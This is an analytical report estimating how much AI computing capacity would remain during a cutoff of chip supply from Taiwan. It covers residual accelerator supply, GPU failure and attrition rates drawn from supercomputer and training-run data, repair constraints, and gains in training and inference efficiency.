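Before it can work in a server, a packaged accelerator also needs a *substrate*, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the larger board below. Insider reports that Nvidia has signed agreements for more substrates with Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea. The Korean supplier offers some protection, but substrates differ between chips, and a manufacturer has to qualify each new one before using it.

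Networking is harder to replace. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system joins 72 accelerators in one rack, along with central processors and switch chips that TSMC also makes. Without the switch chips, the accelerators cannot be assembled into a usable rack. Some buyers could build smaller servers with simpler connections, which would work for many inference tasks but would be a poor replacement in a large training cluster.

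Power supplies, cooling equipment and ordinary circuit boards should be easier to find. Delta Electronics, for example, is a Taiwanese maker of power supplies with large factories in Thailand and China, which could keep producing as long as their parts did not come from Taiwan. Foxconn's server plants in Mexico could likewise finish the servers they had parts for, but would then have to wait for the missing parts.

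There is little public data on how many complete sets of parts exist outside Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* covers only the chip itself and leaves out rack components and networking equipment, which it describes as significant inputs. The finding about packaging and memory therefore does not show that server parts are plentiful. A cautious estimate should assume that some finished accelerators would not get into a server during the cutoff.

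### Why a design cannot simply move

If supply from Taiwan stopped, companies could ask Samsung or Intel to make their existing chips, but the designs would first have to be reworked. Engineers arranged each chip's billions of transistors to fit one factory's process, which has its own rules for transistor size, spacing and wiring. They also used ready-made circuit blocks, including those that connect to memory, that exist only for that process.

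Another manufacturer could use the logical description, but engineers would have to redo the physical layout and check that signals still arrived on time and that no part overheated. The factory would then need new *masks*, the patterned plates used to print the circuit. It would also have to make test chips, wait for engineers to fix any faults, and learn to make the chip with few defects.

Such a port has no standard timeline, but adding up the steps gives a rough range. Designing an accelerator from scratch takes a year or longer, so redoing the layout might take 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that processors are made about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, which suggests about 4 months for the first samples. Testing and correcting them could take 3 to 8 months, where the longer figure includes a second set of samples. The first deliveries from volume production would take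 another 4 months. The total is 17 to 28 months.

AI tools could shorten the layout work, but wafers would still spend months in the factory. A port begun on the first day of a cutoff would therefore add no chips in the first year and few in the second. Changing only the packaging should be faster, taking perhaps 6 to 12 months, if the processor can stay the same. Blackwell processors made in Arizona and packaged by Intel or Amkor are therefore the most likely large addition to supply in the second year.

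### Low, middle and high estimates

As a share of normal deliveries over the same period, the residual supply is:

**residual supply = (weeks of stock + weeks' worth of new production) ÷ length of the cutoff in weeks**

"Normal" here means the pace just before the cutoff. In the middle estimate, 5 weeks' worth of accelerators are outside Taiwan and have the parts they need, and other factories produce at 5% of the normal rate. Over a year, those factories make 0.05 × 52 = 2.6 weeks' worth, so total deliveries are (5 + 2.6) ÷ 52, or about 15% of normal.

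| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators past packaging but not yet shipped | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Share outside Taiwan with all necessary parts | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| One-time supply | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Production outside Taiwan, first year | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Production outside Taiwan, second year | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| **Residual supply over six months** | **10%** | **24%** | **48%** |
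| **Residual supply over one year** | **6%** | **15%** | **29%** |
| **Residual supply over two years** | **4%** | **12%** | **25%** |

The low estimate assumes a sudden cutoff that traps most goods in Taiwan and leaves little new production except China's. The middle estimate adds some output from Samsung and from packaging companies outside Taiwan, and a modest amount of new packaging capacity in the second year. The high estimate assumes that companies have several weeks' warning, redirect nearly all suitable packaging capacity to AI chips and expand that capacity quickly. The shares and production rates are judgments, chosen to fit the evidence on inventories and packaging. New data on where Nvidia's finished goods are, or on packaging in the United States, would justify changing them.

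Over six months, most of the difference between the estimates comes from the initial stock of goods already abroad. Over two years, new production adds more than half the amount of that initial stock in the middle and high cases. The middle estimate of 24% for six months does not apply to a longer cutoff, because the initial stock can be used only once.

The main calculation uses these percentages converted to shares of the installed stock. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, a year of deliveries at the pace just before the cutoff equals ln(2.5), or about 92%, of the stock. Over a year-long cutoff, the residual supply would then add about 5% to the stock in the low case, 13% in the middle case and 27% in the high case. If the stock starts at 45 to 50 million H100-equivalents, the middle case would add 6 to 7 million.

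Without a cutoff, deliveries would have kept growing and expanded the same stock by 150% in a year. The middle estimate, 15% of deliveries at their previous pace, is therefore only about 9% of what would otherwise have arrived.

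## Estimating how fast the chips would be lost

During a cutoff, a few new chips would still arrive, but old ones would fail. The rate of permanent loss, or attrition, is hard to estimate because most published failure figures don't measure it. The evidence supports a rate between 1% and 9% a year, with 4% as a reasonable middle value, but the rate could rise sharply once chips are more than three years old.

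### Interruptions, permanent failures and retirements

A training run on thousands of accelerators usually stops when one of them has an error, and software then restarts it from the last saved copy of the model. This *job interruption* delays the run, but the accelerator that caused it often works normally after a reset. Attrition includes only *permanent failures*, in which nobody can get the accelerator working again. It also excludes *economic retirement*, in which the owner switches off a chip that still works.

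Counting every logged error as a dead chip would greatly overestimate losses. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 GPU failure logs from a single year on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Summit had about 27,800 GPUs, so if every log had meant a dead chip, the laboratory would have had to replace all of them about nine times that year.

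Failure rates can also sound more alarming than they are. Hoffman and Smith (2026) point out in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a 0.01% failure rate guarantees a failure every day. A daily rate of 0.01% adds up to less than 4% a year, and many of those failures would be temporary.

Interruptions still matter for training because they reduce how much a given number of chips can do. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a run of that size at Meta would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart. That leaves 8 useful minutes out of 18, or 44%. Their method divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that only the group with the fault has to restart, which raises the useful share to 80%. Software can therefore recover much of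 the time lost to interruptions, but it can't restore chips that have failed permanently.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

The most quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72.

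**chip-years = 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 = 2,424**

**interruptions per chip-year = (148 + 72) ÷ 2,424 = 9%**

Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives this 9% as an annual failure rate and multiplies it by three to get 27% over three years. The three-year figure should be 25%, because each year's 9% applies only to the chips still working.

The 9% probably overstates permanent losses. Meta counted interruptions and did not report how many of the 220 ended with a dead chip. One bad machine can also interrupt a run many times. In a later run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. A machine removed from a run also may not be broken. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, notes that operators exclude machines for running slowly or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed hardware failures.

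Some omissions lower the estimated rate. Smaller categories of GPU fault, such as errors in the memory on the processor itself, caused another 48 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, and including them would raise the rate to 11%. The count also leaves out any chips that failed while they were not part of the run.

The figure from the later Meta run is much lower. That run used about 32,000 GPUs and was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as H100 servers usually do, that is about 0.1 interruptions per GPU a year. Memory faults and faulty GPU processors caused 30% of the interruptions, so the calculation used for Llama 3 gives about 3% a year. Adding faults on the servers' internal data connections, a category that included some GPU errors, raises the result to 5%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop in processor faults to fixes for particular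 problems and to quick isolation of misbehaving GPUs. Part of the fall from 9% therefore reflects better operations and is weak evidence of how long chips last.

### Counting replacements on Delta

A better measure of permanent loss is the number of chips that operators had to replace. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports this number for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The study covers 608 H100s and 448 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, over a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours.

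The A100s had 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four of the chips. The H100s had 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two chips. Dividing replacements by chip-years gives an annual replacement rate of 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s.

A busy AI fleet would probably lose chips at a higher rate than this. The A100s averaged 51% utilization and the H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept both at around 40 °C. The operators had also replaced faulty hardware during a testing phase before the count began. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

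Each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to the H100's larger memory (96 gigabytes instead of 40). The H100's other components were much more reliable than the A100's. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a report from production clusters in which H100s ran twice as long between failures as A100s, so newer chips are not necessarily more fragile than older ones.

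### What older supercomputers show about aging

Delta's records cover two and a half years at most. The best evidence on longer lifetimes comes from Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, which ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's operation.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, many after about three and a half years. The errors were typical of failing resistors on the GPU's circuit board, so a cheap part could disable an expensive processor. Few of the later GPUs failed, so Titan as a whole had a little over 4,000 failures in 100,000 GPU-years, or about 4% a year.

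That average depended on a supply of new GPUs. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, so the laboratory must have installed over 11,000 replacements to keep about 18,700 running. That is far more than the number of recorded failures, and it includes GPUs replaced during a campaign to fix the circuit boards. If the old boards had stayed in place, as they would have to in a cutoff, the failure rate would probably have been higher.

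*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same data but reaches a much higher estimate. It takes 2.8 years as the average time before a Titan GPU failed and assumes that about 30% of computing hardware is lost each year. That average appears to cover only the GPUs that failed, leaving out the 78% of the older group with no recorded failure. At a loss of 30% a year, only 12% of the GPUs would have lasted six years.

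The evidence from Summit is weaker. Summit ran more than 27,000 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. He was looking for large purchases, so he could have missed smaller numbers of replacements.

| System | What the count covers | Events | Chip-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
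| Llama 3 run | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 220 | 2,424 | 9% |
| Later Meta run | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 205 | about 6,500 | 3% |
| Titan | Failures that often led to replacement | 4,220 | over 100,000 | about 4% |
| Delta, H100 | Replacements | 2 | 243 | 0.8% |
| Delta, A100 | Replacements | 4 | 1,098 | 0.4% |

### Three years or eight

Shilov also helped spread a far more pessimistic claim, that GPUs in AI data centers last one to two years at typical utilization and three at most. He attributed it to an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose identity he said he could not verify. Goedecke traced the claim to a post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, showing what looks like an excerpt from a paid expert interview. In the excerpt, the architect says of heavily used GPUs, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". This is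 one person's guess, and the excerpt contains no failure counts.

Public statements from Google and Amazon suggest much longer lives. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said the company has eight-year-old TPUs in production at "100% utilization", as Goedecke notes. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of those servers were nearly six years old.

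Neither company gave a survival rate. Full utilization shows that customers want the old TPUs that still work, but it doesn't show how many have failed. Amazon might have kept all its A100 servers in service by replacing the GPUs that died. Both companies also benefit when investors believe the hardware lasts.

Even with these reservations, three years is clearly not the physical limit of a GPU's life. Goedecke points out that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled third of Titan survived that long. Three years may be a fair guess at when an owner would want newer ones for economic reasons.

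### Racks of Blackwell chips

The Blackwell generation is too new to have long-term survival data. Nvidia sells many of these chips in the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which copper cabling links 72 of them so they can work almost as one machine. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that this cabling was still unreliable after extensive testing and that the tools for finding faults in it were poor. Nobody had yet completed a very large training run on these racks, though Patel and Nishball expected rapid improvement.

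Linking so many chips also lets faults spread. Prabhudev and Ketkar write in *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* that problems in such a rack can affect several connected trays of servers at once. They add that companies may end up buying 10 to 20% more hardware than they need as a buffer against failures in general.

These reports are about downtime, and technicians can fix a bad cable if they have a spare, so the reports are not evidence that Blackwell chips fail permanently any sooner. But each Blackwell chip draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, so the cooling system must remove more heat and has less room for error. Until there is better evidence, Blackwell should have the same middle estimate as older chips but a wider range.

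### The survival formula

If a share *a* of the remaining chips fails each year, the share left after *t* years is:

**surviving share = (1 − a)^t**

At 4% a year, for example, 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 88% of the chips remain after three years.

| Attrition | One year | Two years | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 4% a year | 96% | 92% | 88% | 82% |
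| 9% a year | 91% | 83% | 75% | 62% |
| Rising with age | 97% | 91% | 82% | 59% |

The last row uses assumed failure rates of 2% a year for chips up to three years old and 15% a year for older chips. These rates roughly match losses among the worst-placed GPUs in Titan's best-cooled section, where just over 60% of those GPUs lasted six years. The calculation starts with the mix of ages produced by 2.5-fold yearly growth, with only 6% of the stock over three years old.

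In the first year, this aging stock loses slightly less than one that loses a steady 4% a year, but by the fifth year it has lost more in total than one that loses a steady 9%. A low failure rate measured on young chips is therefore a poor guide to losses in a long cutoff. In a short cutoff, the choice of rate hardly matters, since even 9% a year removes less than 5% of the stock in six months.

### What wears the chips out

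Engineers often describe failures over time as a bathtub curve. Many parts fail early because of manufacturing defects, few fail during a long middle period, and more fail again as they wear out. On Delta, the time between errors grew about tenfold after the testing phase, and Cui and colleagues saw no later upward trend in the error rate. The failures on Titan at around three and a half years look more like parts wearing out.

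Heat contributes to several kinds of wear. When chips repeatedly heat and cool, their materials expand by different amounts, which can crack solder or loosen contacts. This is one reason servers sometimes lose contact with a GPU. Inside the chip, current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wires, which can eventually break a connection. This happens faster at high temperatures.

An H100 can repair its memory by replacing faulty rows of cells with spare ones, but only up to 512 rows. The A100 has the same limit, even though it has less memory. Delta's operators replaced both of their failed H100s because of memory errors that this mechanism could not fix.

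For wear that heat speeds up, engineers use the Arrhenius equation to estimate the benefit of cooling:

**lifetime when cooler ÷ lifetime when hotter = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_cool − 1 ÷ T_hot)]**

*E* is the energy needed to set off the wear process, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, cooling a chip from 70 °C to 60 °C doubles its expected life. Cooling doesn't prevent failures caused by loose connectors or manufacturing defects, so total failures would fall by less than half.

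Ostrouchov and colleagues found that the reliability of Titan's GPUs depended on how well the machine removed heat. Its cabinets drew in cold air at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the Titan data, shows that GPUs in the top section survived less well than those in the bottom section.

Owners could also try to reduce attrition by running the chips more slowly. A slower chip needs less voltage, so its power use and heat fall by more than its speed does. But the fleet would lose computing power immediately and could make up the loss only over years, as more chips survived. If running 10% slower cut attrition from 4% to 2% a year, the slower fleet would take about five years to match the computing power of one that had run at full speed. If it cut attrition from 9% to 4.5%, this would take a little over two years.

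Slowing the chips down is therefore not worthwhile in a cutoff of a year or less, except for inference, where memory is often the bottleneck and a slower processor reduces output only slightly. Better cooling doesn't reduce output, if the equipment is available.

### Why owners would stop retiring old chips

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. In 2025, Alphabet used six years and Meta five and a half, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. These depreciation schedules are forecasts of how long equipment will be worth using, and a server can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

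The estimated cost of AI depends heavily on how long the chips are assumed to last. Epoch AI modeled a one-gigawatt data center filled with GB200 racks and found that it would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that at the model's assumed prices and usage. Most of the cost is buying the equipment, and an owner cannot recover that money by switching the machines off.

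Rental prices also give owners a reason to keep old chips running. An H100 rented for about $1.70 an hour in 2026, and that rent could fall by 90% and still cover the chip's electricity. It was also higher than the $1.42 an hour that Patel and Nishball estimated in 2025 as the cost of owning and running an H100. A100s, which are less efficient, were still easy to rent in early 2026, according to Goedecke.

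Retiring working chips makes economic sense while newer ones are available. In Goedecke's rough comparison, the B100, a Blackwell chip, draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A data center with a fixed power supply could therefore do 2.5 times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s. During a cutoff, owners would usually have no replacement for an old chip, so they would keep it running.

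Owners would still retire some chips at first. An owner with new chips in a warehouse and no spare power might install them in place of the oldest ones. It would make sense to store the old chips rather than scrap them, since they would be useful as spares or at another site with power available. A severe electricity shortage could also force owners to switch off their least efficient chips, but they could turn those back on later.

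### Repairs without new parts

Attrition depends on repairs as well as on how often hardware breaks:

**attrition = hardware failures per year × share that nobody can repair**

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. That is 24 to 60 failures a year for every 100 machines. If technicians can fix 90% of them, about 2 to 6% of the machines would be lost permanently each year. If a shortage of parts cut the share repaired to 75%, losses would rise to between 6 and 15%, even though the machines broke no more often. These repair percentages are only examples, but they show why losses in a cutoff could be higher than any peacetime rate.

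Data center staff can swap a fan or a power supply, but a faulty accelerator usually goes back to the vendor for replacement. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, found that the schedules of outside service providers were the main limit on how quickly machines returned to use. In a cutoff, vendors would soon run short of replacements, and they could not easily repair faulty accelerators because one failed memory stack can ruin the whole packaged unit. Server plants outside Taiwan could still repair circuit boards as long as they had the components.

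Owners would then have to take parts from broken servers. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and 4% of the accelerators fail in a year. The 320 failures would leave about 280 servers with at least one dead accelerator, which makes them awkward to use for large jobs. Technicians could strip 40 of those servers and use the working parts to repair the rest, leaving 960 complete servers.

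The problem is worse in newer racks, which hold 72 accelerators. At the same 4% annual failure rate, about 95% of these racks would contain at least one dead chip after a year, and the average rack would have three. In the GB200, two accelerators share a circuit board with a central processor, so replacing one chip usually means replacing the whole board. If technicians could not reuse the working accelerator on each removed board, the number of accelerators lost could be nearly twice the number that failed.

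Repaired machines would also be less reliable. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the developers kept them out of large training runs. These machines could still run inference, where a failure interrupts less work.

Training needs spare machines as well as repaired ones. In a simulation based on Delta, Cui and colleagues found that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need 5% extra GPUs to stay available 99.9% of the time if each recovery took 2.2 hours, or 2% if each took five minutes. These spares are part of the surviving stock, so an estimate of training capacity should set them aside instead of counting them as losses.

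### Networking, power and cooling

A working accelerator can become unusable when the equipment around it fails. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, and power supplies caused three. In Meta's later run, network faults caused 36 interruptions, storage drives 30 and cooling two. Many of the drive failures came from a fault in the drives' software, which a manufacturer can fix without shipping hardware.

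Individual network parts rarely fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where each month 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed, and 0.051% of the switches that connect nearby servers had a critical error or crashed. Both rates come to less than 1% a year, and some of the switches presumably recovered after a restart.

But one lost switch can disconnect many accelerators. Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that the server stays connected if one fails, but it would still lose its connection if the second failed before the first was replaced. Switch chips are a particular concern because TSMC makes many of them. Owners with few spares could reconnect the remaining machines in smaller clusters, which would be good enough for much inference but would reduce the size of the largest training run they could do.

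Power supplies, pumps and fans are easier to replace because factories in many countries make them. Cooling failures still need a quick response, since a failed pump can shut down a whole rack within minutes.

### When losses stop being negligible

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* can leave retired chips in its totals because the stock grows so fast. If *g* is the yearly growth factor and *a* is attrition, the share of all chips ever sold that have failed is:

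**failed share = h ÷ (ln(g) + h), where h = −ln(1 − a)**

With 2.5-fold growth and 4% attrition, about 4% of the chips have failed. Ignoring these failures overstates the stock by the equivalent of two and a half weeks of growth. Even at 9% attrition, only about 9% have failed, because most of the chips are too new to have had much time to fail.

Once the stock of chips stopped growing, few new chips would arrive to replace those lost. Even a loss rate of 4% a year would remove nearly a fifth of the stock in five years, not counting new chips.

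New chips might not replace all those lost. In the low estimate of residual supply, accelerators equal to about 5% of the stock arrive during a year-long cutoff, slightly more than would be lost at 4% attrition. In the second year, new production adds less than 2%, so the stock starts to shrink. In the middle estimate, second-year production adds about 9% of the original stock, which exceeds losses at 4% attrition but only roughly matches them at 9%.

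## Measuring how much more the same chips can be made to do

Failures might take about 4% of the chips each year, but better software can raise the output of the rest much faster than that. The main calculation captures this as algorithmic efficiency, which needs separate values for training and inference:

**training efficiency gain = computation once needed to train a model of a given capability ÷ computation needed now**

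**inference efficiency gain = chip time once needed for a task at a given quality ÷ chip time needed now, on the same type of chip**

The comparison has to use the same type of chip, because faster performance on a new chip doesn't help an owner who can't buy one. The evidence suggests a gain of about sixfold a year for training, with a very wide range, and about threefold a year for inference, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to sixfold.

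### Where the gains come from

Developers can reach the same capability with less computation by designing a better model, filtering useless text out of the training data, or improving reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

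The same advances produce small models that match older, larger ones. A small model needs less arithmetic and memory for each answer, so one chip can serve more users. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). A smaller model probably explains much of that drop, along with cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

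Faster serving software gets more answers out of the same model. Reading a prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but they often sit idle, waiting for memory, while the model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes several ways to use this idle capacity. Software can group many users' requests so the chip fetches the model's numbers from memory once for the whole group. It can also process new prompts while the chip is writing answers to earlier ones. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass. Speculative decoding multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2, but most providers probably use it already, so an estimate for a supply cutoff shouldn't count that gain again.

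Chips can also use less precise arithmetic. An 8-bit number takes half as much memory as a 16-bit one, and an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Models usually lose little quality if engineers choose carefully which calculations to run at lower precision. Finally, engineers can raise *utilization*, the share of a chip's peak speed spent on useful work, by writing better code and reducing the time chips spend waiting for each other.

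### What older chips cannot use

Better training methods and smaller models help on any chip with enough memory, but the number formats a chip can calculate in depend on its hardware. Nvidia built 4-bit arithmetic into its Blackwell chips, while the earlier Hopper generation goes no lower than 8 bits. A Hopper chip such as the H100 can store a model's numbers in 4 bits to save memory, but it must convert them to a larger format before calculating. The older A100 doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point format either.

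Memory is the other main limit. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, contains 1.6 trillion numbers but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. This saves much arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that H200s could serve this model to a few users at a competitive cost, but lacked the memory to serve many at once. Kimi K3, a larger model, has 2.8 trillion numbers, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. That is nearly all the memory of 18 H100s, leaving almost no room for users' requests.

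Newer chips therefore outperform older ones by much more when running agents than their peak speeds suggest. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack ran 57.5 agents and each H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a 41-fold difference, though the chips' 8-bit speeds differ only about 2.5-fold.

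More memory, 4-bit arithmetic and fast links between the rack's 72 GPUs presumably explain most of this gap, and a software update can't add any of them to an H200. But some of the gap is due to a lack of software tuning. Quilici and colleagues point out that Nvidia and the developers of vLLM, a popular serving program, have not concentrated on making Kimi K3 run well on Hopper chips such as the H200. They would have good reason to do that in a cutoff.

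### Speed-ups on unchanged chips

The cleanest evidence for software gains comes from running the same job on the same chips at different dates. Patel and Nishball report this comparison for H100s training a model the size of GPT-3. With 16-bit arithmetic, utilization rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, and training throughput rose 57%. With 8-bit arithmetic, utilization rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, a 34% gain.

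Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic lowers utilization but doubles peak speed. An owner who used 16-bit arithmetic in January and switched to 8-bit by December would have gained a factor of 2 × 39.5 ÷ 34, or 2.3. If its owners had already switched, half of the stock could not repeat this gain, because 4-bit arithmetic would require Blackwell chips.

Utilization also cannot exceed 100%, so even perfect software could get only 85% more work from a cluster that starts at 54%, and no real cluster comes close to that limit. Inference may have more room for improvement. Epoch AI compared its model of inference with 111 test runs on Nvidia GPUs and estimated that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed. The memory figure includes delays in moving data between chips, so better software could recover only part of the shortfall.

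Gains come fastest when a chip or a model is new. AI Beat (2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 chips served the model DeepSeek-R1 2.77 times as fast in April 2026 as six months earlier on MLPerf, an industry speed test. One change was to use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported a 100-fold improvement in the 26 days after the release of DeepSeek V4, mainly because the first version of the software was so slow.

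Projecting such rates over a year or two would be a mistake. But about 60% of the installed computing power would be less than a year old when a cutoff began, so its owners might still get some of these early gains.

### Measuring training efficiency

Tests on unchanged chips capture faster software but miss better training methods, because they train the same model each time. To include better methods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models from different years. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability score for each model, and then related the scores to the computation used in training:

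**capability = k × ln(training computation) + b**

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. A higher *b* means that a developer needs less computation for the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

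**yearly training efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

The central estimate is sixfold, but the range runs from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold. Many older publications quote a threefold figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), published before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

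This method counts only the final training run. Training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, can take little computation, but someone must first train the large model, so Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. A reasoning model can also earn a higher score by using more computation on each answer, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. The sixfold figure is therefore unsuitable for estimating how many users a cluster could serve.

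AI companies can measure the gain more directly because they know how their models improve with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so efficiency has risen about 3.3-fold. But some methods work better in larger runs. If the company used its new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The smaller figure is more relevant to a cutoff, which would leave companies little room to scale up.

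Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months at the 8-bit utilization Patel and Nishball report. Kaplan adds that outside estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates would have attributed too much of the progress to computing power rather than better methods.

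Kaplan also published data on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, below o1. Much of the recent improvement must therefore have come after pretraining.

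In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that reasoning models anyone can download still improved about half as fast as the best models of that kind when pretraining loss was held constant. The reinforcement learning and longer answers behind these gains both take computing power.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Hardly anyone publishes how much chip time a task takes, so most estimates of inference efficiency start from prices. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the decline at about 30-fold in the latest year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

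The range is wide partly because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. In Roodman and Bye's data, they fall at a rate of 75-fold a year at that point, but only 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A falling premium makes AI cheaper to buy without saving any chip time. The choice of test also matters, since prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games and puzzles.

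Prices also fall much faster for the cheapest model than for the market as a whole. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted 21,024 posted prices for each model's capability. Its main index fell by about 40% a year, equivalent to a 1.7-fold annual gain. Six of its reference points might be unreliable because models may have seen the test answers in training, and leaving them out could remove a decline nearly that large. The index measures the price per token, but a newer model may use many more tokens for the same job. Zhu could not establish that quality-adjusted prices per completed task had fallen at all.

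To get from prices to efficiency, one has to remove the effects of better hardware and lower margins:

**inference efficiency gain = price decline ÷ (hardware improvement × fall in margins)**

If the price of a task falls tenfold while hardware becomes 1.3 times as cost-effective and competition halves the ratio of price to cost, the remaining gain is 10 ÷ (1.3 × 2), or 3.8-fold.

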